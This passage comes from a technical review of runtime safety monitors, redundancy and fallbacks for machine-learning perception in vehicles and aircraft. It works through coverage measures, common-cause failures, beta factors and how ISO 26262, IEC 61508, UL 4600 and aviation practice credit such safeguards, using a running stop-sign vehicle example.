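Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that compare the system's outcomes with and without the monitor. They give each outcome a safety score *S*, which falls when a prediction leads to danger, and a mission score *M*, which falls when the system stops doing its job. Both scores can include consequences over the rest of a drive, so an error counts for more if it leads to a crash ten seconds later.

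For *n* test inputs, let the subscript 0 stand for the detector alone, *m* for the detector with its monitor, and *p* for a perfect detector. The three measures are:

- Safety gain: SG = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*S*ₘ(*x*ᵢ) − *S*₀(*x*ᵢ)]
- Residual hazard: RH = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*S*ₚ(*x*ᵢ) − *S*ₘ(*x*ᵢ)]
- Availability cost: AC = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*M*₀(*x*ᵢ) − *M*ₘ(*x*ᵢ)]

Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, and residual hazard is what remains. Their sum is the hazard of the detector without a monitor. Availability cost is the driving or other useful work that the monitor prevents. Averages over a test set only estimate these quantities, because the full definitions weight every possible input in the ODD by its likelihood. The estimates are accurate only if the test set represents the ODD.

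Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and emergency braking. In each run, a pedestrian steps out suddenly from between parked cars. The monitor stops the car if the image contrast is too low or if a detection appears in front of the car from nowhere. They ran the scene 53 times, altering the images with smoke, glare, rain, sensor faults and other disturbances, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

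| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first method, the detector was wrong in about 25 percent of frames. The monitor flagged three quarters of those errors and raised false alarms in only 6.5 percent of frames. By the second method, 15 percent of runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor. The monitor prevented only half of those collisions and reduced driving time by 80 percent.

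Availability falls so sharply because one alarm ends the drive. The monitor raised an alarm, justified or false, in about a quarter of all frames, and each run lasted up to 220 frames. The stop-sign vehicle would have the same problem because it stays stopped.

There were only about eight collisions without the monitor and four with it, so the true share it prevents could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which favours the monitor because a late alarm can still prevent a collision. But the disturbed images probably caused more alarms than ordinary driving would.

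The choice of safety score can also hide harm that the monitor causes. In another example from Guerin and colleagues, a drone that has lost its position looks for a safe place to land. The monitor examines each candidate site at higher resolution and rejects it if it appears to contain a road or building. If no site is left, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The monitor removed four fifths of the hazard when scored by how well it rejected unsafe sites, but only a third when scored by where the drone would land. Rejecting a good site can leave the drone with a worse option, so the safety gain can be negative.

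Likewise, if the engineers of the stop-sign vehicle count only the signs it runs, they will treat unnecessary stops as lost driving time, not as a danger. Their safety score should include the rear-end collisions those stops could cause. They also need separate results for fog and clear weather, because the danger of stopping is different in each.

### How much warning a monitor gives

Warning time is worth measuring separately from accuracy, because monitors with similar accuracy scores can differ widely in how early they warn. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (2024) tests monitors for an artificial pancreas, a device that controls blood sugar. For high blood sugar in adults, a monitor that accounted for uncertainty gave 22.2 minutes of warning on average, compared with 1.9 minutes for one that did not. Their accuracy scores were 0.63 and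 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sharifi and colleagues tested forecasts three seconds ahead, based on the time a person needs to take over a vehicle travelling at about 50 km/h. They used a simulated aircraft that steered itself along a runway and a simulated car that kept to its lane, each with a camera and a neural network. The forecasting model used the network's recent outputs, the vehicle's recent deviation from its path, and conditions such as weather to predict a range of possible deviations. The monitor could raise an alarm when the middle of that range exceeded the limit or, more cautiously, when the 99.5th percentile did.

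The table gives the results for the best of the four forecasting models. Recall is here the share of breaches that the monitor predicted.

| Requirement | Recall, middle forecast | Recall, cautious forecast | Precision, middle forecast | Precision, cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 metres of the centre line | 98.5% | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5 degrees | 61.8% | 93.2% | 80.4% | 30.8% |
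| Car within 5 metres of the track's centre line | 62.7% | 98.5% | 88.0% | 60.5% |

The cautious forecast caught many more breaches, but more than two thirds of its alarms about the aircraft's heading were false. Extending the forecast to 12 seconds generally made it less accurate. Developers therefore have to trade warning time against both misses and false alarms. Computing time was less of a problem, since the best model needed about 2 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card.

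Some features of the test made the task easier. A prediction counted as correct if the aircraft was over the limit at any time in the next three seconds, even if it was already over the limit when the monitor made the prediction. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one, so it was easy to predict that it would still be off course a moment later. The test data also came from the final part of each run, and the model had trained on the earlier part. Testing on new runs and scoring first warnings separately would give better evidence. The alarms triggered no fallback, so the results show how well the monitor forecasts breaches but not how many it would prevent.

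Three seconds of warning might be enough for the fast car on a dry road, since it travels 50 metres in that time and needs 43 metres to stop. On a wet road it needs about 55 metres, so even a perfect three-second forecast would come too late. The engineers have to base the required warning time on the worst braking conditions in the ODD.

### An aircraft that can slow down first

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) covers the response to an alarm as well as the alarm itself. It describes an aircraft that taxis using a neural network to find the centre line in camera images. The monitoring system makes three position estimates of its own, using satellite navigation, conventional image processing that looks for the painted line, and movement calculated from acceleration. A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. Another monitor checks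 whether the camera images resemble the training data, so that the aircraft can resume normal taxiing after a temporary problem.

If the aircraft strays too far or the system predicts that it will, the system can slow or halt it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. It also gives the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. The stop-sign vehicle could likewise slow down in light fog and stop only if visibility gets worse. Cautious alarms would then interrupt its operation less, although a slow car in fog is a hazard to traffic behind it.

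Cofer demonstrated the system with networks that the team had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitoring system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These demonstrations show that the arrangement can work, but they don't measure how often it prevents runway exits or how much it improves safety. A badly trained network may also fail in more obvious ways than a good one.

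The developers generated the selector and the component that issues commands from formal specifications, with mathematical proof that both meet those specifications. The proof rules out some software errors but cannot show that a position estimate is right. The estimates also depend on one another. The image-processing program can reset the satellite-based position, and the acceleration-based estimate starts from the better of the image-based and satellite-based estimates. If the image-processing program locked on to the wrong painted line, all three estimates could contain the same error. Cofer also asks whether developers can always build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. If they can't, the monitor needs as much assurance work as the learned component does.

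### When training weakens the monitor

Some engineers hope to measure a monitor once and reuse the result whenever they retrain the component. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this is safe. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car in CARLA and saved five versions at different stages of training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, tracked obstacles using conventional software and a laser scanner, a different sensor from the controller's. It triggered emergency braking when a crash was imminent.

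Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination. The scenarios combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The researchers then replayed each drive with the monitor. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car and avoided the crash by luck. They defined coverage as the share of the controller's unmonitored crashes that the monitor prevented.

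The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had more training and was safer when it drove without the monitor.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
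| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The monitor made every version safer, but the monitored car was less safe with the better controller at every traffic level. With twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26 percent less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18 percent more often with it. The monitor prevented 60 percent of version 5's crashes, but it would have had to prevent at least 66 percent to make version 5 as safe as the monitored version 2.

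Version 5 had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor handled well, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were of kinds the monitor could not prevent. If the engineers had kept the coverage figure from version 2, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels, which is 39 percent below the measured rate of 0.174.

A separate sensor did not prevent this. It guards against some common-cause failures but does not keep the controller's mix of failures constant.

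Terrosi and colleagues describe the result as proof that the effect can occur, which is enough to refute a safety argument that assumes it can't. They do not suggest that it will be common in real vehicles. Their car crashed at least once every few kilometres without the monitor, they followed only one sequence of training, and the difference in normal traffic was small.

The experiment may also understate the problems of adding a monitor, because the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. False alarms occurred in about one frame in every 100 to 250, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average at ten frames a second. If each had triggered hard braking in traffic, some might have caused rear-end collisions. A controller that learned bolder manoeuvres could trigger more such braking even if it would have completed the manoeuvres safely.

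### Measuring again after an update

The stop-sign vehicle could have the same problem. In this invented example, the vehicle approaches 1,000 signs with each version of its detector. The monitor catches every miss caused by fog but none of the others, which might come from stickers or branches.

| Detector version | Missed in fog | Missed for other reasons | Monitor's coverage | Signs the vehicle runs |
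|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 80% | 2 |
| Update A | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| Update B | 2 | 3 | 40% | 3 |

Both updates improve the detector. With update A, the vehicle runs as many signs as before, even though coverage falls from 80 to 50 percent. With update B, it runs more. A fall in coverage is therefore a reason to check the whole vehicle, but does not by itself show that the vehicle has become more dangerous.

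Retraining can easily produce this pattern. Ferreira and colleagues recommend storing the data that a monitor flags as unsafe and using them to improve the model. This improves the detector, but mostly on failures that the monitor already covers. Developers should also look for misses that raised no alarm, for example by having people review a sample of junctions where the vehicle did not stop. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using a monitor's alarms in training would further weaken its coverage, but leave this to future research.

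When the learned model is updated, engineers need to measure the monitor again together with the new model, even if the monitor has not changed. Terrosi and colleagues call for a joint assessment of the controller and monitor after every change to the learned component. Guerin and colleagues likewise say their measures apply only to a particular model and ODD.

Engineers can reuse some of the earlier work. The visibility monitor depends only on the camera image, so it gives the same alarms on the same recordings whichever detector is installed. Engineers can run the new detector on those recordings and check which of its misses coincide with a timely alarm. A monitor that uses the detector's uncertainty or inner layers has to process the recordings again, and its alarm threshold may need adjusting. The team also needs new closed-loop tests, because the updated detector may make the car brake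 at different moments, which changes what the detector and monitor receive next.

Measuring coverage separately for each cause of failure can reduce the work, but only if coverage within each cause stays the same when the detector changes. For example, if the new detector works in thick fog and its remaining misses occur in thin fog, the monitor may not raise an alarm for them. The team would then have to check the misses at each fog level instead of reusing one figure for all fog.

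The measurement also requires more test signs as the detector improves, because misses become rarer. To estimate a coverage of around 50 percent to within 10 percentage points, engineers need about 100 misses. At the original detector's rate of 10 misses per 1,000 signs, they would have to test about 10,000 signs. With update A, which misses four per 1,000, they would need about 25,000. They can collect misses faster by choosing difficult signs, but they must then weight the results by how often each difficulty occurs on the road.

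An update can also make a monitor less worthwhile. With update A, the monitor prevents two missed signs per 1,000 instead of eight, but its fog alarms stop the vehicle as often as before, so availability does not improve. The engineers might then allow the vehicle to drive in somewhat thicker fog before the alarm sounds. That changes the monitor, so they would have to measure the new combination before relying on it.

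## Calculating credit for monitors, redundancy and fallbacks

Once engineers have measured the detector and the monitor together, they can calculate how much credit the monitor and the in-lane stop deserve. They need three probabilities for a single demand, which here means one approach to a stop sign:

- *p*, the chance that the detector fails dangerously, so that the vehicle would run the sign
- *m*, the chance that the monitor misses this failure, given that it has happened
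- *f*, the chance that the fallback fails after the monitor has raised the alarm

The vehicle runs the sign if the detector fails and either the monitor stays silent or the fallback does not work. The harm per demand, counting each sign the vehicle runs as harm, is therefore

*p*(*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

Suppose that *p* is 0.001, *m* is 0.01 and *f* is 0.02. In a million approaches, the detector fails 1,000 times. The monitor misses 10 of these failures and raises the alarm for the other 990, and the in-lane stop fails in about 20 of those 990. The vehicle runs about 30 signs instead of 1,000, so the harm per demand is about 0.00003, a 34-fold reduction.

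### When fog defeats the monitor too

The most common mistake in this calculation is to measure *m* on the wrong approaches. It must be measured on those where the detector has failed, because the monitor's miss rate can be much higher there than in general. Suppose that a tenth of the detector's failures are caused by banks of fog around the sign, with clear road in front. The monitor checks the overall view, so it misses all of these. It still misses only 1 percent of the other failures, so *m* becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109. The harm rises to about 0.00013 and the reduction falls to 8-fold. Failures caused by fog occur on only one approach in 10,000, so they would barely change a miss rate measured on randomly chosen approaches.

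The table gives the results for a million approaches, in which the detector fails 1,000 times.

| Case | Failures the monitor misses | Failures of the fallback | Signs the vehicle runs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common cause | 10 | 20 | 30 | 34-fold |
| Fog causes a tenth of failures and blinds the monitor | 109 | 18 | 127 | 8-fold |
| The same, with a perfect fallback | 109 | 0 | 109 | 9-fold |
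| The monitor detects the fog, but half of the stops in fog fail | 10 | 67 | 77 | 13-fold |

A perfect fallback barely helps in the third case because it never receives the alarm. If one cause accounts for a tenth of the detector's failures and the monitor always misses those failures, the monitor and fallback can't reduce the system's failure rate more than tenfold, however well they handle the rest.

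Engineers can also use credit to relax the detector's requirement, which makes an error in *m* more dangerous. If the vehicle is allowed to run one sign in 500, a 34-fold credit would let the detector miss 6.7 percent of signs. If fog turned out to cause a tenth of those misses and also blind the monitor, the vehicle would run 0.85 percent of signs, more than four times the limit.

Showing that *m* is low takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1 percent of failures, a team needs about 300 detector failures, all caught by the monitor. If the detector fails once in 1,000 approaches, observing that many failures takes about 300,000 approaches.

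### Adding the cost of false alarms

The formula leaves out needless stops, which can cause rear-end collisions. To include them, engineers have to estimate how many collisions each hazard causes. Suppose that running a sign leads to a collision one time in 20, and a needless stop one time in 1,000. Without the monitor, the vehicle has 50 collisions in a million approaches. With the monitor, it still runs 30 signs, which leads to 1.5 collisions.

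If the monitor also stops the vehicle needlessly once for every 100 signs on the route, those stops add 10 collisions. The total is then 11.5, so the monitor reduces collisions about 4-fold, not 34-fold. At one needless stop for every 20 signs, the monitor causes slightly more collisions than it prevents. A stop in thick fog counts as needless here if the detector would have found the next sign anyway.

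In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. They treat needless braking as a hazard with its own safety requirement. They also warn that making the car react more reliably in one rare scenario can raise the risk of false reactions throughout the drive, so engineers have to add up the risk over all scenarios.

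### The beta factor

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, deals with common causes through a beta factor, β. This is the share of a channel's failures that strike a second, similar channel at the same time. If each channel fails with probability *p*, both fail with a probability of about

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

For *p* = 0.001, full independence would give one joint failure in a million demands. With β at 10 percent, the rate is one in 10,000, nearly all from shared failures. As in the fog example, redundancy can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of ten.

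Engineers rarely measure β. They score the design on a checklist of measures such as physical separation and the use of different technologies, then use the standard's tables to convert the score for a pair of channels into a value from 0.5 to 10 percent. Those values are for hardware failures and don't apply to the errors of a learned model. Werling and colleagues mention the beta factor as one option but point out that it is hard to estimate because rare failures provide little data.

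The same issue arises in the fault trees that Dong and colleagues use to break a vehicle's safety target down into targets for its components. When an accident requires two failures at once, engineers can multiply the two probabilities only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, they have to use the probability of the second failure given the first, as the formula above does with *m*.

### Whether two learned channels fail independently

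Doubts about whether redundant components fail independently are older than machine learning. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which separately written programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. The programmers had all worked from one specification, and people can misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. Similarly, two detectors trained on the same images may both miss stop signs with stickers if the images contain none.

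Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday photographs. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the networks always fail together. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when each had its own set of images. Using a different network design or different starting values made almost no difference.

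If two networks each fail with a small probability *p* and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail together with a probability of about ρ*p* + *p*². For *p* = 0.001 and ρ = 0.57, adding a second network would cut failures by less than half. For small *p*, ρ plays the same role as β. The lowest correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for these pairs is more than five times the highest β in the IEC 61508 tables. However, their networks got between 9 and 34 percent of images wrong, and the rarer errors of a good detector might overlap less.

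Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving networks different views of the same object lowered the correlation more effectively than the other measures, but not enough to treat the failures as independent.

Evidence from street scenes is closer to the stop-sign vehicle's situation. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven detectors on the same camera images from the CARLA simulator and compared all 21 pairs. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two versions of one design, were both wrong on 14.5 percent of objects, counting misses and false detections. The pair's results imply an average error rate of about 19 percent, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on at most 3.6 percent of objects. FCOS and SSD, which differ more in design,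 were both wrong on 7.1 percent, compared with at most 3.9 percent if their errors were independent.

Adding detectors reduced errors, but each addition helped less than the one before. One detector was wrong on 19.4 percent of objects, two different designs were both wrong on 9.6 percent, and all five designs in the main experiment were wrong together on 4.4 percent. Five cameras feeding copies of one detector did less well than the five designs, with all the copies wrong together on 9.7 percent.

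Different kinds of sensor should share fewer errors. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a laser-scanner detector separately on 187,544 labelled objects from recorded drives. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their published shares.

| Distance | Missed by camera | Missed by laser scanner | Missed by both | Missed by both if independent | Laser scanner's miss rate when the camera has missed |
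|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 58% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 28% |

If the laser scanner backs up the camera within 10 metres, engineers should use a miss rate of 28 percent for it, not 16 percent. Across all ranges, distance explains part of the overlap between the two sensors' misses, since faraway objects are hard for both to detect, but the overlap persists close to the car. These rates are for single frames, so they are higher than the share of objects that a car would miss throughout an approach.

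Weather can also degrade two sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that fog reduces a camera's contrast and a laser scanner's range, while radar works well in poor visibility. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) cites a hazard analysis that found reflective and transparent objects to be a common problem for cameras and laser scanners. Radar would be a good second sensor for detecting a stopped car in fog, but it can't read a stop sign.

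On this evidence, two learned channels trained on similar data should not count as independent. Engineers can still give them credit for redundancy if they measure how often both fail on the same demand. However, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation between failures takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly, so much of the expected reduction in testing is lost.

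### Three sensors and a vote

Werling and colleagues describe a design with three perception channels, based on camera, laser scanner and radar. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of them request it. A single channel therefore can't prevent braking by missing an object or trigger it by detecting one that isn't there.

In their introductory example, the three channels miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 test encounters. Since a channel with no observed misses could still fail, the calculation adds one to each count of misses and two to the number of encounters. The estimated failure probabilities are thus 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two channels miss the pedestrian is

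*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃

This comes to about 1 in 90,000. A team that tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so knowing the design cuts the testing a hundredfold.

The saving depends on assuming independence, which Werling and colleagues do only for this first analysis. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, some condition hides the pedestrian from two channels at once. The true failure probability would then be about ten times the estimate, but there is about a 90 percent chance that 1,000 tests would include no such encounter.

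Werling and colleagues look for such conditions by varying factors such as speed, rain and the angle of an obstacle on a test track and measuring how far away each channel detects the obstacle. They then connect the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which, with a probability distribution for each. Stationary objects, for example, are difficult for both radar and laser scanners, which can fail to separate them from the background. Rain can shorten detection distances and lengthen braking distances at the same time, so treating the two as independent would underestimate the risk.

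In a worked example with invented figures, the car meets a vehicle that has stopped partly in its lane. A simulation of 100,000 encounters gives a severe injury rate of about 1.1 per million hours, while the acceptable rate for all scenarios combined is 0.15. The main cause is the car's speed. At higher speeds, all three channels detect the obstacle later and the car needs more distance to stop. The example therefore limits how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

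For the stop-sign vehicle, a lower speed limit would likewise reduce *f* and could also reduce *p*.

### Splitting integrity levels

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by faults, has rules that limit the credit for redundancy. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D demanding the most rigorous protection against faults. Ordinary quality management ranks below A. Engineers may split a requirement between redundant parts and develop one or both parts to a lower grade. For example, a requirement at D can become two at B, or one at D and one under ordinary quality management. When the split is between a function and its monitor, the standard recommends the higher grade for the monitor.

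The split is valid only if the parts are sufficiently independent. Engineers must check this with a dependent-failure analysis, which looks for common causes of failure and for failures that spread from one part to another. If the detector and the monitor share a computer, for instance, a software fault in the detector could use up the memory and freeze the monitor.

Each part must also meet the original requirement by itself. If the requirement is that the vehicle halts at every stop sign, the visibility monitor can't meet it on a clear morning, when nothing triggers its alarm. The engineers therefore can't use this monitor to justify developing the detector to a lower grade, even if measurements show that the monitor prevents many missed signs.

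Werling and colleagues encountered the same problem with their three channels. The vote keeps a software fault in one channel from affecting the car, but all three channels still have to keep the grade of the original requirement, because each one sometimes misses an obstacle and so can't meet that requirement alone. Werling and colleagues suggest a revised standard that would allow a numerical analysis of how faults and perception errors interact. Until then, redundancy can lower the calculated risk of a learned system, but ISO 26262 still requires the same rigour in developing its parts.

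### A simple channel that may be perfect

Engineers can avoid the problem of correlated failures if one of the two channels is extremely simple. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, consider a complex channel A and a simple channel B, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. B is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in service. They show that the chance of the system failing on a demand is at most

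*p*ₐ × *q*

where *p*ₐ is the chance that A fails on that demand and *q* is the chance that B is imperfect.

If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, engineers assume the worst case, that it fails every time A does. Whether B contains a fault is settled before a demand arrives, so it doesn't depend on whether A fails on that demand. Engineers can therefore multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect, without assuming that the channels' failures are independent. If A's probability of failure on a demand, *p*ₐ, is 0.001 and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the system's probability of failure on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

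Assessors never know the two probabilities exactly, and their doubts about them may be linked. For example, a misunderstood requirement could make A less reliable than they think and also make B imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for this, so an assessor has to estimate three numbers. They also extend the method to needless activations, which matter for a monitor that can stop a car in traffic.

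The stop-sign vehicle's visibility monitor can't receive this kind of credit. Engineers know that it misses failures caused by stickers and branches, so *q* is 1 and the bound is no better than the detector's own failure rate. A program that only prevents the car from exceeding a set speed is a better candidate because it is small enough to check mathematically and its input is a measured speed rather than an image. But it addresses a much narrower hazard, and an error in the speed measurement would still make it fail.

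### The Simplex pattern for learned controllers

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha describes in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), is a common way to use a simple channel with a complex controller. The complex, high-performance controller, which can be a neural network, normally drives the system. A simpler controller that engineers can verify stands by, and decision logic switches between the two.

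At each step, the logic checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if the complex one stayed in control for one more step. If not, the logic switches to the simple controller immediately. The logic checks the vehicle's physical state, so the cause of the complex controller's error doesn't matter. When the logic and its inputs are correct, *m* and *f* should both be close to zero.

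Suppose a learned controller is driving the fast car at 60 km/h towards a stop line whose position the car already knows. The simple controller needs 43 metres to stop on a dry road. If the switching logic runs ten times a second, the car covers another 1.7 metres between checks, so the logic must switch to the simple controller about 45 metres from the line unless the car is already slowing down enough. On a wet road, it must switch at about 56 metres. Logic that assumed a dry road would switch too late on a wet one, even if its program contained no error.

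The Simplex logic, like the forecasting monitors described earlier, cannot help if it gets the stop line's position from a detector that has missed the sign. Simplex can therefore justify much credit for protecting against a learned controller's errors, but little for protecting against errors in the perception that feeds the logic. The taxiing aircraft avoided this problem because its monitors had their own position estimates.

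### Patterns from aviation

Aviation has long paired complex functions with simpler safeguards. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the usual arrangements still work when the complex function is a neural network. Aircraft developers assign each function an assurance level from A to E, where A requires the most rigorous development. A function with no safeguard must meet all the requirements of its full level.

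| Pattern | What it protects against | Typical levels | Difficulty with a learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active monitor | Wrong outputs | Monitor A, learned function C | The monitor must recognise an unsafe output |
| Backup | Loss of the function | Backup A, learned function C | The learned function must notice its own failure |
| Runtime assurance, a general form of Simplex | Wrong outputs and loss of the function | Monitor, switch and backup A, learned function C | The monitor must detect every failure under all operating conditions |
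| Input partitioning | Known weak areas of the learned function | Full level for every channel | Each channel must be correct on its own share of the inputs |

Runtime assurance has the best record. Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that it works in aviation, citing an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. But they are unsure whether developers can meet the conditions for lowering a learned function from level A to level C. The monitor must detect all of the function's failures, and the function itself must still reach level C. Fenn and colleagues know of no agreed method for meeting the second condition.

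Input partitioning earns no credit, even though it uses two channels. Fenn and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance system for drones that uses neural networks for most inputs and a lookup table where the networks perform poorly. Only one channel can handle any given input, so if that channel fails, the system loses the function for that input. The networks save memory and power, but they need the full level of assurance.

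Some safeguards reduce only one kind of error. For example, one design enlarges the box around each detected object so that the box is certain to contain it. This can compensate for boxes that are slightly too small, but not for a missed stop sign, which has no box to enlarge.

Two of their warnings apply to the stop-sign vehicle. Developers can take assurance credit only once, so if they already lowered the detector's level when designing the whole vehicle, they can't lower it again when designing the perception system. The boundary around the learned function also matters. If the software that evens out the light and shrinks the image feeds both the detector and the monitor, it needs the same level as the monitor. Otherwise, a fault in less carefully developed software could disable the monitor.

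Fenn and colleagues also describe a monitor with its own sensor, which checks for conditions known to impair the learned function. For the stop-sign vehicle, the sensor could measure fog directly. This would remove the shared camera as a common cause of failure, but the sensor would measure the air around the car and might not detect a fog bank at the sign. They cite critics who argue that the main function will usually have better sensors than its monitor and that the monitor should use them too.

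### Arguing for the value of *m*

How far a calculation can be trusted depends on the case for its inputs. In a report by the consultancy Adelard for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide argument templates for systems with learned components. The monitor template includes recovery actions and three guards, which cover the environment, the component's health and its behaviour. In the stop-sign vehicle, the visibility monitor would be the environmental guard. A check for a frozen camera image could serve as the health guard, and a check that the planned braking is strong enough could serve as the behaviour guard.

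A separate claim must justify that the guards are sufficient in combination. Work on this claim should expose any common cause of failure, such as a camera that all three guards depend on.

Bloomfield and colleagues ask developers to look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and to record how they resolved them. Suppose the claim is that the monitor misses at most 1 percent of the detector's failures. A recorded case in which the detector failed in a fog bank and the monitor raised no alarm would be evidence against the claim. Finding that the test included no fog banks around signs would leave the claim open but weaken the evidence for it. In the worked example, this gap in the test should lead the engineers to replace 0.01 with a higher value until they have tested such cases.

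The template does not supply a value for *m*. Bloomfield and colleagues describe combining doubts into a numerical level of confidence as a research topic, and they expect many assessments to end in a qualitative judgement that the remaining doubts are insignificant. An assessor can still calculate the credit for several plausible values of *m*. If the vehicle is acceptable with an 8-fold reduction, the engineers don't have to justify the 34-fold figure.

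### How five schemes treat an added monitor

A PCMM or MLTRL rating would not show the difference between a 34-fold and an 8-fold reduction. Under AMLAS and UL 4600, that difference could decide whether the safety argument succeeds, because the engineers have to justify the detector's requirement or the vehicle's remaining risk. ISO 26262 would not allow a lower grade for the detector with either reduction.

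| Scheme | What changes when engineers add a monitor | Proof of independence |
|---|---|---|
| PCMM | The detector's scores stay the same, and the monitor can receive scores of its own | None |
| MLTRL | The system's level stays the same or falls under the lowest-part rule, although the estimated risk for one requirement may fall | None |
| AMLAS | The detector's allocated requirement can become less demanding | Left to the vehicle's safety case; the companion method SACE requires an independent monitor and a search for common causes |
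| UL 4600 | The monitor becomes part of the argument that the vehicle's risk is acceptable | No fixed test; the developer has to argue, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable even if one cause defeats both parts |
| ISO 26262 | The parts can have lower integrity levels if the requirement can be split | A dependent-failure analysis, and evidence that each part meets the original requirement alone |
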